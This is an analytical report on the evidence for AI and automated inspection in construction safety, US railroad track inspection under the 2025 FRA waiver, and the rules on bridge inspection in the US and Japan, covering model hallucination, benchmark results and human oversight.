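Developers train an *object detector* on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around a fixed list of things, such as helmets, vests and excavators. The detector can find those things quickly but cannot report anything else. Deciding whether the scene is safe requires a further step. *Automated Detection of Construction Opening Safety Risks Using Computer Vision* describes a system with both steps. Its object detector had a recall of 95% and a precision of 94%, while the part that judged whether fall protection broke the rules was 85% accurate.

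A *vision-language model* is a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. A user can ask it which hazards a photograph shows, or whether the scene breaks a particular rule. The user can add a rule by rewriting the question instead of labelling thousands of new pictures. However, the model can describe hazards that are not there, an error researchers call *hallucination*.

Some systems combine an object detector with a vision-language model. In *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026), the detector first finds the objects, and the vision-language model then receives these detections as part of its prompt.

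### How often models invent hazards

*Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination on 260 photographs from a public image collection, US workplace-safety inspection records and earlier research. Two people with three and four years of experience in construction safety labelled 421 hazards in ten categories. About 70% of the hazards involved slips and trips, falls, or people being struck by something. The two agreed strongly on the 52 photographs they both labelled independently (0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

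The main model was GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023. The researchers used it in nine ways, starting with a prompt that simply asked "What safety hazards are present?" A more structured prompt told the model to list what it could see and report only hazards that this evidence supported. Two other additions made a larger difference:

- *Similar photographs.* The software searches 1,040 other labelled photographs for the five most similar to the new one and gives the model their labels.
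- *A checklist.* The model may report a hazard only if it sees at least one sign of unsafe behaviour, one unsafe physical condition and one missing or failed safety control.

The full system combines these, looks up regulations for each confirmed hazard and writes a report. The table gives seven of the nine results. The hallucination rate is the share of reported hazards for which the photograph showed none of the required evidence.

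| How the researchers used GPT-4V | Precision | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 45.1% | 65.8% | 55.0% |
| Structured prompt | 61.2% | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| Simple question, then a check of each answer | 75.8% | 70.6% | 18.5% |
| Checklist | 90.2% | 86.1% | 8.1% |
| Similar photographs | 95.0% | 89.8% | 4.3% |
| Similar photographs and checklist | 98.7% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
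| Full system, including the report | 93.9% | 89.6% | 6.1% |

These rates imply that GPT-4V, when asked the simple question, found about 277 of the 421 hazards and reported about 337 false ones, more than one per photograph. The full system found about 377 and reported about 25 false ones.

The hallucination rate depended more on the method than on the model. Switching from the simple question to the full system cut the rate from 47.8% to 5.4% for GPT-4o and from 44.9% to 4.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may invent fewer hazards.

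The full system would probably do worse on an unfamiliar site. The test pictures and the 1,040 reference pictures came from the same three sources, although the researchers made sure that no scene or project appeared in both sets. When none of the five retrieved pictures showed the right kind of hazard, the hallucination rate was 26.3%, compared with 3.8% when at least one did. The people who labelled the hazards used the same list of visible signs as the system's checklist, which gives the system an advantage it would not have with an inspector who judged hazards differently.

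The checklist can cause the model to miss hazards when no worker is in the picture. Under its rule, the model reports nothing if the photograph shows no unsafe behaviour, so it would not report an open shaft photographed during the lunch break. An inspector would want to know about the shaft before anyone came back. The test photographs probably included few such cases, because adding the checklist to the similar photographs did not lower recall.

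The system also introduced errors when it wrote the report. In a few cases, after reading the regulations, it mentioned hazards it had not confirmed. This may explain why the hallucination rate rose from 1.0% to 6.1%, although the overall loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. About 9% of the regulations the system retrieved were irrelevant.

### One photograph of a scaffold

In one published example, GPT-4V was asked the simple question about a photograph that includes a scaffold. It named distraction and reduced awareness as hazards, but the reviewer judged that nothing in the picture supported either. GPT-4V did not mention the danger of falling from the scaffold, which the full system reported.

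Orooje and colleagues present this as a success for the full system, but its answer is questionable too. It reported a fall hazard "linked to visible elevated structure" but also stated that it observed no unsafe worker behaviour, so under the checklist it should have reported nothing. They warn that models tend to associate scaffolds with falls and may report a fall hazard even when the platform has proper guardrails. The full system may have made the same mistake here, or it may have been right for a reason that its rule does not allow.

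### GPT-4o and four safety experts

*Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models* (La Fata, Barone and Cammarata, 2026) used experts with much more experience: three fire-service professionals and a labour inspector, each with 30 years in workplace safety. They rated the danger in 102 photographs, half from building sites in Sicily and half from Google. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored each photograph from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.4 or more as a hazard that needed action.

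The experts judged 92 of the photographs hazardous, and GPT-4o flagged 64 of these, a recall of about 70%. Its precision was 94%, only slightly higher than the 90% it would have had by flagging every photograph, since 90% of them were hazardous. Flagging every photograph would also have caught all 92 hazardous ones.

The published ratings also show how much the result depends on the cut-off, the score at which GPT-4o's answer counts as an alert. In the table, only the cut-off changes, and the experts' verdicts stay fixed.

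| Lowest score that counts as an alert | Hazardous photographs flagged, out of 92 | Safe photographs flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 |

GPT-4o gave 31 photographs a score of exactly 0.3, and the experts considered 26 of them hazardous. A safety manager who read 0.3 as "fairly safe" would therefore usually be wrong. The last column is only a rough guide to false alarms because just ten photographs were safe.

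### Tests of newer models

*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on photographs from real inspections at more than 50 construction locations in China. In one task, the model chose the main hazard from four similar options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the other, it described the hazard or said there was none.

| Model | Chose the right hazard | Correctly judged whether there was a hazard |
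|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8% | 67.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 40.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 66.5% |

The scores are probably lower than the same models would get on ordinary site photographs, because the researchers looked for difficult ones. Some of the reference answers are also debatable. When reviewers re-examined 60 hard cases that Gemini had got wrong, they kept the reference answer in 78% of them.

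Kimi K2.5 and a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, made different kinds of mistakes. About half of Kimi's serious failures were plausible descriptions of the wrong hazard, and another 31% were false alarms in safe scenes. The smaller model mostly missed hazards, often answering that the scene was safe. A company that switched to a smaller model could get fewer false alarms and wrongly conclude that its sites had become safer.

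Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, tested Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, on rules from the New York City building code. When the researchers gave the model the rules directly, its recall was 72%. They then used software to break each rule into true-or-false checks joined by "and", "or" and "not", and other programs to detect the objects in the photograph and how they were arranged. These steps raised recall to 93%, although the reported scores imply that precision fell from about 87% to 81%.

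That tradeoff is worthwhile if a person reviews the alerts. The inspector can also see which check failed. But the software would not report an unusual hazard that its rules don't cover.

The same paper gives examples of wrong compliance judgements by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The examples show that stronger models still make such mistakes, but not how often they make them.

### Hazards that a photograph does not show clearly

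Many hazards are the absence of something, such as a guardrail. A detector can learn to recognise guardrails, but to report a missing one it also has to recognise that an edge needs one. In the Chinese test, failures were concentrated in scenes involving barriers, scaffolds, signs, housekeeping and temporary electrical equipment, where the danger often depends on a rule or a small detail.

One of the Sicilian photographs shows workers near a concrete pump. The experts noted that the workers had no helmets or gloves and were too close to the pump, inside its operating area, where its arm could crush them. GPT-4o mentioned the risk of crushing, but it also cited the high-visibility vests and the fencing, and it did not confirm whether anyone wore a helmet. It gave a score of 0.3, so the photograph counted as safe even though the model had named the main hazard.

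Loads are even harder to assess, because a photograph does not show weight or the condition of a hook. In another picture, the experts worried that a crane hook might fail or a wooden block might slip, and gave an average rating of 0.81, while GPT-4o again gave 0.3. La Fata and colleagues attribute the difference to the experts' knowledge of how such work goes wrong.

A single image also cannot show what happened before or after it was taken. Workers may have removed a guardrail to bring in materials and be about to put it back, or they may have left it off for a week. Video would help, but the system Orooje's team built takes about 3.6 seconds per image, which is too slow to check every frame.

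Other hazards lie outside the frame. A photograph may show a worker's harness but not whether the rope is attached to anything. The people who write the reference answers usually have only the same photograph, so a recall of 90% means the model found 90% of the hazards that people could see in the picture, which may be fewer than 90% of those on the site.

The full system's recall was 77% on blurred photographs, compared with 94% on photographs without blur, poor light or obstructions. The researchers recommend retaking poor-quality photographs or having a person review them. Otherwise, "no confirmed hazard" could mean either that the scene was safe or that the image was too poor for the software to detect a hazard.

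### Fluent answers that hide uncertainty

A vision-language model can describe an invented hazard as clearly as a real one, so readers can't easily tell them apart from the wording. Asking the same question in different words can reveal the model's uncertainty. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this with Molmo-7B, a small open model, on one safety rule. A single prompt gave 86% precision and 48% recall, while a majority vote over ten prompts with the same meaning gave 58% precision and 80% recall.

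Rewording the question changed the model's answers, which suggests that those answers were uncertain. An inspector who saw only one answer would not know that nine similar questions might have produced a different one. Showing how the ten answers split, such as six to four, would convey the uncertainty more honestly than one confident paragraph.

*Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini and other models on 1,100 photographs and scored their answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. This score can mislead researchers. "The worker near the edge is wearing a harness" and "The worker near the edge is not wearing a harness" are similar sentences, but only the second describes a violation. Precision and recall for each hazard are therefore more useful to a safety manager.

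### What happens when people use the output

The tests above compare the software's output with reference answers, so they do not show whether an inspector would find more hazards with it. Orooje's team showed sample reports to a site safety manager and a safety coordinator, each with three years of experience. Both found the full system's reports easier to check than GPT-4V's simple answers, some of which they considered implausible. Neither used the system to inspect a site, and the researchers make no claim about speed or the quality of decisions.

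La Fata's team describes an experiment that did measure how many hazards people found, using building designs. American civil engineering students who used ChatGPT 3.5 identified about 40% more hazards than those who did not. This is encouraging for planning, where a list of possible dangers is useful even if some never arise, but a site inspector has to know which dangers are actually present.

The same review covers a system in Hong Kong that used ChatGPT 3.5 and computer vision to write daily construction reports from site videos. The system reduced the time and effort of documentation, but it would make the site safer only if staff used the time they saved to look for hazards or fix them.

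To learn whether inspectors find more hazards with the software, researchers would need a comparison like the one proposed earlier for crack-finding headsets, on sites where a separate team had recorded the hazards.

### Claims of fewer injuries

Companies ultimately want these systems to reduce injuries. In *ConstructAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list fewer safety incidents among the benefits of a system already in use. They give no figure, time period or control group in their summary, so the claim is weak evidence that the software prevented injuries.

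Even a precisely measured fall in injuries after a contractor buys an AI system may not be due to the system. Suppose a contractor averages 10 injuries a year, has 15 one year and buys the system in response. If the next year is average, injuries will fall by a third even if the system has no effect. Injuries may also fall because the firm did less work, finished the most dangerous stage of a project or introduced extra training at the same time.

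American employers usually adjust for the amount of work with an injury rate per 100 full-time workers:

injury rate = number of injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The adjustment does not account for the other explanations. To test those, a company would need to compare its results with those from similar sites that did not have the system over the same period, preferably chosen at random.

Such a trial would have to be large. If injuries occur independently and both groups work the same hours, an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% reduction would require roughly 350 injuries in the control group and 280 in the group using the software. A single contractor may not have that many injuries even over several years. It could get an earlier answer by having independent inspectors count unguarded edges and similar hazards at both sets of sites, without telling them which sites used the software.

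### More photographs checked, but perhaps less watchfulness

The best argument for these tools is that they can check the photographs workers take between a safety manager's inspections. Contractor's *What AI Can–and Can’t–Do for Jobsite Safety* points out that one manager often oversees several active sites and that risks build up between inspections. The system that Orooje's team built takes 3.6 seconds per photograph, so it would check 1,000 in about an hour.

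A model that misses 30% of visible hazards could still be valuable if nobody would otherwise have looked at the photographs. It would be a poor substitute for an inspector's visit, because an inspector can look behind a stack of materials, check whether a rope is attached and ask what the crew plans to do next.

The main concern is that people may look less carefully when software also checks for hazards. Melvin Keyani, safety director at the contractor Dornan Engineering, warns in an article republished by CMAA, an association of American construction managers, that relying on alerts can make supervisors less vigilant and distract them from planning and physical safeguards. This is his opinion, not an experimental result, but it fits the earlier finding that soldiers given headset cues missed more of the threats that the cues did not mark.

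Keyani also criticises companies that judge a system by how many alerts it produces. A rising count could mean more hazards, better detection or more false alarms. He suggests measuring how quickly supervisors respond and whether workers' exposure to serious hazards falls and stays lower.

A company could also check directly for lost vigilance by having supervisors record the hazards they see before opening the software's list, and tracking whether they find fewer on their own over time.

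## Automated track inspection on US railroads

In 2026, four of the largest US railroads began using a federal waiver that lets them replace some human track inspections with measurements from passing trains. The industry calls this *automated track inspection* (ATI). The equipment mostly measures the position of the rails and, unlike crack detectors, does not depend on learned image recognition. ATI is still a useful case for studying AI inspection because it is replacing part of the inspectors' work on lines in daily use, and the railroads have to report the results.

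### How a train measures track

*Track geometry* is the position and shape of the two rails. It has five main measures:

- *Gage* is the distance between the rails.
- *Crosslevel* is the difference in height between them.
- *Warp* is the change in crosslevel along the track.
- *Alignment* is how far a rail strays sideways from its intended line.
- *Profile* is how far a rail dips or rises along its length.

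The sensors sit on a locomotive or railcar and do not touch the track. Lasers and cameras locate each rail relative to the vehicle. Inertial sensors record how the vehicle itself tilts and bounces, so that a computer can subtract this movement. To calculate profile, the computer compares the rail's height *h* at one point with its average height at two points 31 feet apart:

profile = *h*(*x*) − [*h*(*x* − 15.5 ft) + *h*(*x* + 15.5 ft)] / 2

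If the two outer points are level and the rail sags by an inch between them, the result is −1 inch. The same calculation with sideways positions gives the alignment.

Automated equipment measures gage to within 0.04 inches and profile to within 0.06 inches, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021). An inspector on foot with good hand tools will probably measure only to within an eighth of an inch, and one riding along the track will notice only larger deviations.

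Equipment on a train also measures the track under the train's weight, which GoRail, an industry advocacy group, emphasises as an advantage. Rails on weak ties can spread apart under a locomotive and spring back afterwards, so an inspector who measures the empty track may miss the defect.

### What the equipment does not measure

Track inspectors look for much more than bad geometry. In a 2023 letter, the Federal Railroad Administration listed problems that automated inspections cannot detect directly, including poor drainage, overgrown vegetation, bad crossties (the beams under the rails) and defects in switches, crossings and the bars that join rails. Judge Smith (2024) quotes the letter in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*. In FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*, Brad Kerchof, a former director of research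 and tests at Norfolk Southern, adds washouts, worn rail surfaces and trees that hide signals. Kerchof nevertheless supports fewer visual inspections.

Railroads also use cameras, 3D scanners and ground-penetrating radar, often with machine learning to interpret the results. In *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), the Federal Railroad Administration judged that nobody had yet proved these systems to be as accurate or reliable as visual inspections, and that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by the federal rules. Image recognition has improved since then, but the waiver requires only geometry measurement.

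### Pilot tests and lawsuits

Federal rules generally require a person to inspect busy main lines twice a week. Railroads can add machine inspections freely, but they need permission to reduce the human ones. In September 2018, federal regulators let BNSF test reducing them on about 1,350 miles of track, mostly in Nebraska and Wyoming. In each phase, BNSF ran more machine inspections and fewer visual ones, and it had to meet stricter safety limits before moving to the next phase.

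The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), sued to stop the test and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT v. Department of Transportation*, 2019). The judges accepted the agency's argument that it could not test a reduced inspection schedule while inspectors kept to the old one.

Five other railroads ran similar tests. The six programmes lasted 18 to 32 months, but several railroads never cut inspections below the legal minimum, which limits the evidence on reduced inspections. CSX, for example, ran its programme for 32 months without trying to cut visual inspections below twice a week.

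BNSF reduced its visual inspections, and in 2021 the Federal Railroad Administration granted it a waiver covering its test area and its main line from Chicago to Los Angeles. When the agency refused to extend the waiver to more lines, BNSF sued. In June 2024, a federal appeals court ordered the agency to allow the expansion. An advisory committee of railroads, unions and suppliers had ended its work on track inspection that March without agreeing on new rules.

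### The 2025 request and decision

On April 24, 2025, the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked for a waiver that would let its members cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a narrower version on December 5, 2025, and opened it to all railroads.

| | What the railroads requested | What the agency allowed |
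|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine inspections of geometry | At least monthly | At least monthly |
| Deadline for geometry defects | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for the more serious defects | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to the old inspection schedule | After two consecutive months above the defect limits | From the next inspection week |

Federal rules sort track into classes, and a higher class allows faster trains but requires more exact geometry. An ordinary defect drops the track one class, so trains would have to slow to the lower class's speed limit. The serious defects, called "multiclass drops", lower the track by two or more classes.

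The agency requires railroads to "protect" serious defects by a deadline, which they can do by slowing trains until a crew makes the repair. *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report in The Hill, instead describes this as a deadline for repairs. The time limit starts only after a qualified employee has checked the data. The agency set no number of hours for this check and asked only that railroads do it promptly.

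The waiver applies while a railroad stays at or below two limits:

100 × geometry defects / miles tested ≤ 2.0

100 × multiclass drops / miles tested ≤ 0.1

A railroad that tests 1,000 miles can therefore have up to 20 defects, at most one of which can be a multiclass drop. If the railroad exceeds either limit, inspectors go back to the old schedule until both rates are low enough again. Railroads must not impose a temporary speed limit just before a test to keep defects out of the count and then lift it without doing any work.

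Each month, railroads must report defects, missed inspections, derailments and how far they have cut visual inspections. The agency will publish these reports with its own analysis. Railroads must also notify the agency within 24 hours of any derailment on track covered by the waiver, however little damage it causes. The waiver lasts five years, and after the first year the agency will consider whether to allow fewer visual inspections.

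People still check the machine's output. An employee may dismiss an alert, for example if the sensors misread the gap in the rail at a switch, but only after reviewing the data. Someone must then measure every remaining defect on site. Reviewing the data first is sensible because a normal measurement on empty track does not prove that the machine's reading under load was wrong.

### The comparison of 4.54 with 0.01

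The best-known figures in the dispute, 4.54 defects found per 100 miles by machines and 0.01 by people, come from BNSF. Judge Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, presented them as the company's own observation. The Associated Press describes the 4.54 slightly differently, as the rate for machines and reduced human inspections together on the test lines.

Other BNSF figures show how the human rate can be so low. Stephens (2024) reports in *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* that the company told the agency its inspectors had found 4,796 geometry defects in 39.2 million miles of inspections. Over the same period, its geometry cars found 64,657 while covering 97% fewer miles.

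| | Visual inspections | Geometry cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles inspected | 39.2 million | About 1.2 million |
| Geometry defects found | 4,796 | 64,657 |
| Defects per 100 miles | 0.012 | About 5.5 |

The machines found roughly 450 times as many defects per mile as visual inspections did, and about 13 times as many in total. These ratios show that machines are much better at finding geometry defects, and the union agrees, but they can't show how much a visual inspection is worth.

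First, the raw counts include only geometry defects, which are hard to detect without instruments. If an inspector finds a broken joint bar, a blocked drain and a rotten tie but no geometry defect, the comparison includes the miles inspected but none of those defects.

The defect rate also depends on how often a railroad inspects the track. An inspector who covers the same mile twice a week makes 104 trips a year, and a defect that a crew repairs after the first trip is not there to find on the second. The same is true of automated testing. In North Dakota, according to testimony from BNSF Railway (2021), automated testing rose from 9,380 miles to 23,212 over two years, while the defect rate fell from 12.33 to 2.32 per 100 miles. The rate fell by 81%, but the number of defects found (the rate multiplied by the miles tested) fell by only about 53%, from roughly 1,157 to 539. The track seems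 to have improved, though by less than the drop in the rate suggests.

This also affects the waiver's limits. Suppose 1,000 miles of track develop 40 new defects a month, and crews repair each one once a machine finds it. With one test a month, the rate is 4.0 defects per 100 miles, and the railroad loses the waiver. With two tests, each finds about 20 defects, so the rate is 2.0 and the railroad keeps it. More frequent testing improves safety by finding defects sooner, but a lower rate does not mean that fewer defects are forming.

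The limit of 2.0 is still fairly strict. The government's survey vehicles recorded 4.5 to 5.1 geometry exceptions per 100 miles each year from 2022 to 2024, based on totals from the Federal Railroad Administration (2024). The rate of 4.54 that BNSF cited as proof of the technology's success would be more than twice the limit.

### The railroads' case

The railroads argue that frequent measurement prevents derailments by finding small deviations before they become dangerous. BNSF reported a 63% fall in its geometry defect rate on the Chicago to Los Angeles line, comparing three months of 2021 with 2020. Norfolk Southern reported a nearly fivefold fall during its test between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio. More frequent testing may explain part of both figures, as it did in North Dakota. By November 2021, no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any test line, but this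 does not cover derailments with other track causes.

The railroads also argue that inspectors would use their time better. During Norfolk Southern's test, inspectors found defects in switches and similar equipment at a higher rate, and the company attributed this to inspectors spending less time looking for geometry defects. This is the most relevant evidence in the railroads' favour because it concerns defects that the machines can't measure. But a higher rate could also mean that the switches were getting worse, and the company ran and reported the test itself.

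Norfolk Southern's pilot also included at least three machine inspections a month, while the waiver requires only one. With monthly machine inspections, a geometry defect would exist for about 15 days on average before a machine passed over it. A railroad that runs only one a month therefore can't assume it will match the pilot's results, though the defect limits give it a reason to run more.

The railroads say that defects the machines can't detect will produce symptoms in the track geometry. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads told the Associated Press that if ties and ballast (the crushed rock under the track) stop working properly, the rails will move. This argument is good when many ties decay gradually. It is weaker for a cracked rail or joint bar, which can hold the track in place until it breaks, and it does not apply to a tree in front of a signal.

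### The union's case

BMWED supports the equipment but opposes using it as a reason to inspect less. Tony Cardwell, the union's president, calls it "a glorified tape measure". In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision* (Cardwell, 2025), he thanks members for sending the agency photographs and reports of defects they had found, and asks them to keep recording those that the machines miss. Such records show that inspectors find defects the machines miss, but not how many of those defects inspectors would still find in time on a weekly schedule.

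The union also says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that people have to find the rest. The figure is consistent with the agency's long list of problems unrelated to track geometry, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the defects are. Automated inspection could be more or less important than the percentage suggests, depending on which defects cause most derailments.

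Roy Morrison, the union's safety director, also argues that an inspector who covers the same track twice a week notices when something has changed, sometimes before knowing what it is. This is plausible, but as noted earlier, inspectors who knew the Memphis bridge well overlooked its fracture for years.

The clearest cost of fewer inspections is that visible defects wait longer for someone to find them. If inspections are *T* days apart, and an inspector notices the defect with probability *p* each time, the average wait is

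average wait = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The first part is the average time until the next inspection, and the second is the delay from inspections that miss the defect.

| Visual inspections | Average wait if inspectors always notice the defect | Average wait if they notice it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.8 days | 5.3 days |
| Once a week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| Twice a month | 7.6 days | 22.8 days |

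The waiver therefore doubles the wait, and the railroads' original request would have more than quadrupled it. An extra five days could matter a great deal for a broken joint bar, though it hardly matters for a slowly rotting tie. More careful inspections could make up for some or all of the delay. If inspectors noticed a defect 50% of the time on the old schedule and 80% of the time on the weekly one, the average wait would be 5.3 days under both.

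Whether inspectors get time for more careful work depends on staffing. Kerchof worries that a railroad might give each inspector a larger territory and lay off the others, which would also leave fewer people for emergency inspections after floods or in extreme heat. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) reports that Jared Cassity of SMART-TD, another rail union, suspects the real aim is to save labour, since nothing had stopped the railroads from using more machines. Gary Wolf, a derailment investigator who supports the railroads, says they can't justify the expense of running both systems in full. That may be true, but his argument is about cost and doesn't show that fewer visual inspections are safer.

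### The 2026 roll-out

Union Pacific started using the waiver on March 29, 2026, on about 2,200 miles of track, according to the union BMWED. BNSF followed on April 5 in its southern territory, with its northern territory due on July 5, for a total of about 23,900 miles. The union says it has received confirmation that both companies cut visual inspections to once a week where the waiver was in effect by spring. CSX began in July and Norfolk Southern in August, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology.

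The defect limits apply to the average for a whole reporting group, and the railroads chose groups of very different sizes. Union Pacific divided its track into ten groups of about 220 miles each, while BNSF used broad "North" and "South" territories. A large group's average can hide a bad stretch. In a group with 12,000 miles of track, a 100-mile stretch with 20 defects would have ten times the allowed rate but would add less than 0.2 defects per 100 miles to the group's average. But a railroad with large groups also has more to lose, since exceeding the limit would restore the old inspection schedule across thousands of miles.

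Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports no track-caused derailments on the covered lines about five months after the program began. This is good news but weak evidence. The United States had 382 reportable track-caused derailments in 2020, and the covered routes make up about 1% of a national network of roughly 140,000 miles. Their average share over five months would be 1.6 derailments (382 × 0.01 × 5/12). At that rate, they would have none about one time in five by chance alone, and more often if they were already safer than average.

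The monthly reports could eventually provide a better test, because they will cover more railroads and show where railroads actually reduced visual inspections. To use them well, the agency would need to compare similar lines with and without the reduction, and count defects unrelated to track geometry as well as derailments.

### The derailments near Altoona

Derailments in Pennsylvania have made the waiver part of a local dispute. Norfolk Southern trains derailed near Altoona in February, March, August and October 2026, and at least 100 cars left the track across the four months, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026). John Joyce, the area's representative in Congress, asked the railroad why its routine inspections had not identified the risk. He also asked the railroad and the federal agency whether they would investigate the causes.

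*Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (Kibler, 2026) reports that five more cars derailed in the city on December 1. Nobody was hurt, and no hazardous material escaped. It was the fifth derailment of the year on the railroad's tracks in Blair County and the 20th since 2014.

BMWED says the waiver has covered the track through Altoona since August 2. The February and March derailments happened before that date, and those of August 11 and October 23 happened after it. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror in October that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). The company's statement is narrower than the headline's claim that local inspection is "not automated", since Norfolk Southern does use automated inspections there in addition to human ones.

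If the company's account is correct, a reduction in visual inspections under the waiver cannot have caused the first four derailments, because there was no reduction. These derailments are evidence that automated inspection failed only if investigators find a geometry defect that the equipment should have caught. Railcar faults and the way a crew handles a train can also cause derailments. Track problems caused only a quarter to a third of US train accidents between 2001 and 2020.

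The waiver may help answer Joyce's question. Norfolk Southern must notify the agency within a day of any derailment on the track the waiver covers. If the track caused the derailment, the railroad must also include an analysis of the cause in its monthly reports. But the Altoona data can't show whether weekly visual inspections are safe. In its decision, the agency ruled out judging this with data from any railroad that had not reduced its inspections.

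## What inspection rules leave to the human in the United States, Japan and the European Union

The railroads needed a waiver because federal rules set how often a person must inspect track. Rules for bridges and other structures also reserve some tasks for people. US bridge rules require a qualified inspector on site. Japanese guidance requires a close look every five years but encourages the use of supporting tools. The European Union regulates the AI itself, although its strictest rules probably do not cover most inspection tools.

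### United States: a qualified person at the bridge

The National Bridge Inspection Standards require a bridge's owner to provide at least one qualified team leader, who must be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* (2026), searched the full text of these federal regulations and found no mention of AI, automation or drones. The word "remote" appears only in a definition of probability.

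The strictest requirement applies to *nonredundant steel tension members*, officially called fracture-critical members until 2022. Inspectors must examine them from within arm's length, normally at least every two years.

These rules specify who inspects and from how far away, but not how many defects the inspector must find. At Purdue, inspectors working at arm's length found 65% of the cracks in painted steel, and the Memphis inspectors missed a fracture even though the arm's-length rule applied to them. A drone system that found 80% of cracks would still not satisfy that rule.

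Drone pictures and AI output can therefore add to an inspection more easily than they can replace part of it. If the team leader is at the bridge and directs the flight, the standards don't prevent the team from using the images as evidence. But if a pilot flies alone and an engineer reviews the pictures in an office the next day, no team leader has taken part at the bridge. Images can show inspectors where to look on the critical steel members, but inspectors still have to go to those members unless the federal rules change.

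Professional rules add a second limit. The model law that US engineering licensing boards use as a template defines *responsible charge* as full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, including the ability to answer questions about decisions. The American Society of Civil Engineers also says that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. Suppose an application suggests condition state 2 for a cracked girder and the engineer accepts it. Samsami argues that if the engineer can't later explain why the crack was not severe, they may be in trouble under licensing law even without breaking any rule about AI.

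Owners can also be stricter than the federal text, as Virginia was when it judged its headset system not ready for real inspections.

### Japan: close visual inspection and a catalogue of tools

Japan has about 730,000 bridges and requires engineers to inspect each one every five years, or about 150,000 a year, according to Nagasaki University's *産官学連携で生成 AI を活用した持続可能な橋梁管理の実現へ* (2025). The basic method is *close visual inspection*, in which the inspector gets near enough to assess damage by eye.

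Japan's transport ministry guidance from 2019 lets inspectors use another method if they judge that it would lead to a diagnosis as sound as one from close visual inspection. This is more flexible than the American arm's-length rule, but the inspector has to make a hard decision and needs to know how often the tool misses damage on that kind of bridge.

The ministry also publishes a performance catalogue of inspection-support technologies. DRONE.jp reports that, in principle, the ministry requires the use of technology from the catalogue on the national highways it manages directly. The policy does not cover bridges that cities and towns manage.

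Practitioners have not always adopted new technologies that the rules permit. In a ministry survey, some said this was because close visual inspection remained indispensable. If an inspector has to visit every part of the bridge anyway, a drone survey is an extra cost unless it shortens the visit or finds more damage.

A 2024 revision of the guidelines has increased the paperwork because it calls for a more detailed record of the grounds for each diagnosis. Nagasaki University and three partners therefore tried using generative AI to draft the diagnosis. In April and May 2025, they gave it inspection data from 13 bridges, and it proposed a soundness rating and written findings for each. The partners considered the drafts useful, but 13 bridges are too few to show how often a plausible draft would lead an engineer to the wrong rating.

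### The system from NTT ME and Ina City

On September 10, 2026, NTT ME, a company that maintains telecommunications equipment, announced a drone and AI system for inspecting bridges, developed with Ina City in Nagano Prefecture (NTT ME, *橋梁点検業務全体の効率化を支援する橋梁点検システムを開発し試行*, 2026). One program handles the inspection plan, drone photography, field notes and final report. The AI marks cracks in concrete and corrosion on steel for engineers to check, and estimates how much steel has corroded away.

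Ina manages more than 700 bridges and has to inspect about 140 a year. Some inspections need a large inspection vehicle or workers on ropes, and the city hopes that drones will reduce costs and dangerous work at height. NTT ME gives no detection rates and plans to verify the system's effectiveness with the city from the 2026 fiscal year.

Engineers can check some of the output much more easily than the rest. They can often see in a sharp photograph whether a line is a crack, but not how much steel is missing under the rust. To measure that, someone has to hold an ultrasonic probe against the steel, a step that a related NTT project hoped to replace with photographs. If an owner stopped using the probe altogether, the engineer would be responsible for a thickness that nobody had checked.

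### A framework in which AI only proposes cracks

Yuki Murata and three colleagues give the AI a narrower job in *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability*, the proposal for concrete decks mentioned earlier. The work has four steps:

1. The inspector photographs the deck.
2. The software draws lines where it suspects cracks.
3. The inspector reviews the lines and decides where to concentrate.
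4. The inspector examines the deck up close, measures the damage and writes the record.

The software does not estimate crack width, because the result depends on where along the crack someone measures, and Japanese practice treats the inspector's measurement on site as the official value. Leaving width out of the software's output avoids the width errors that were the main problem in Virginia's headset experiment.

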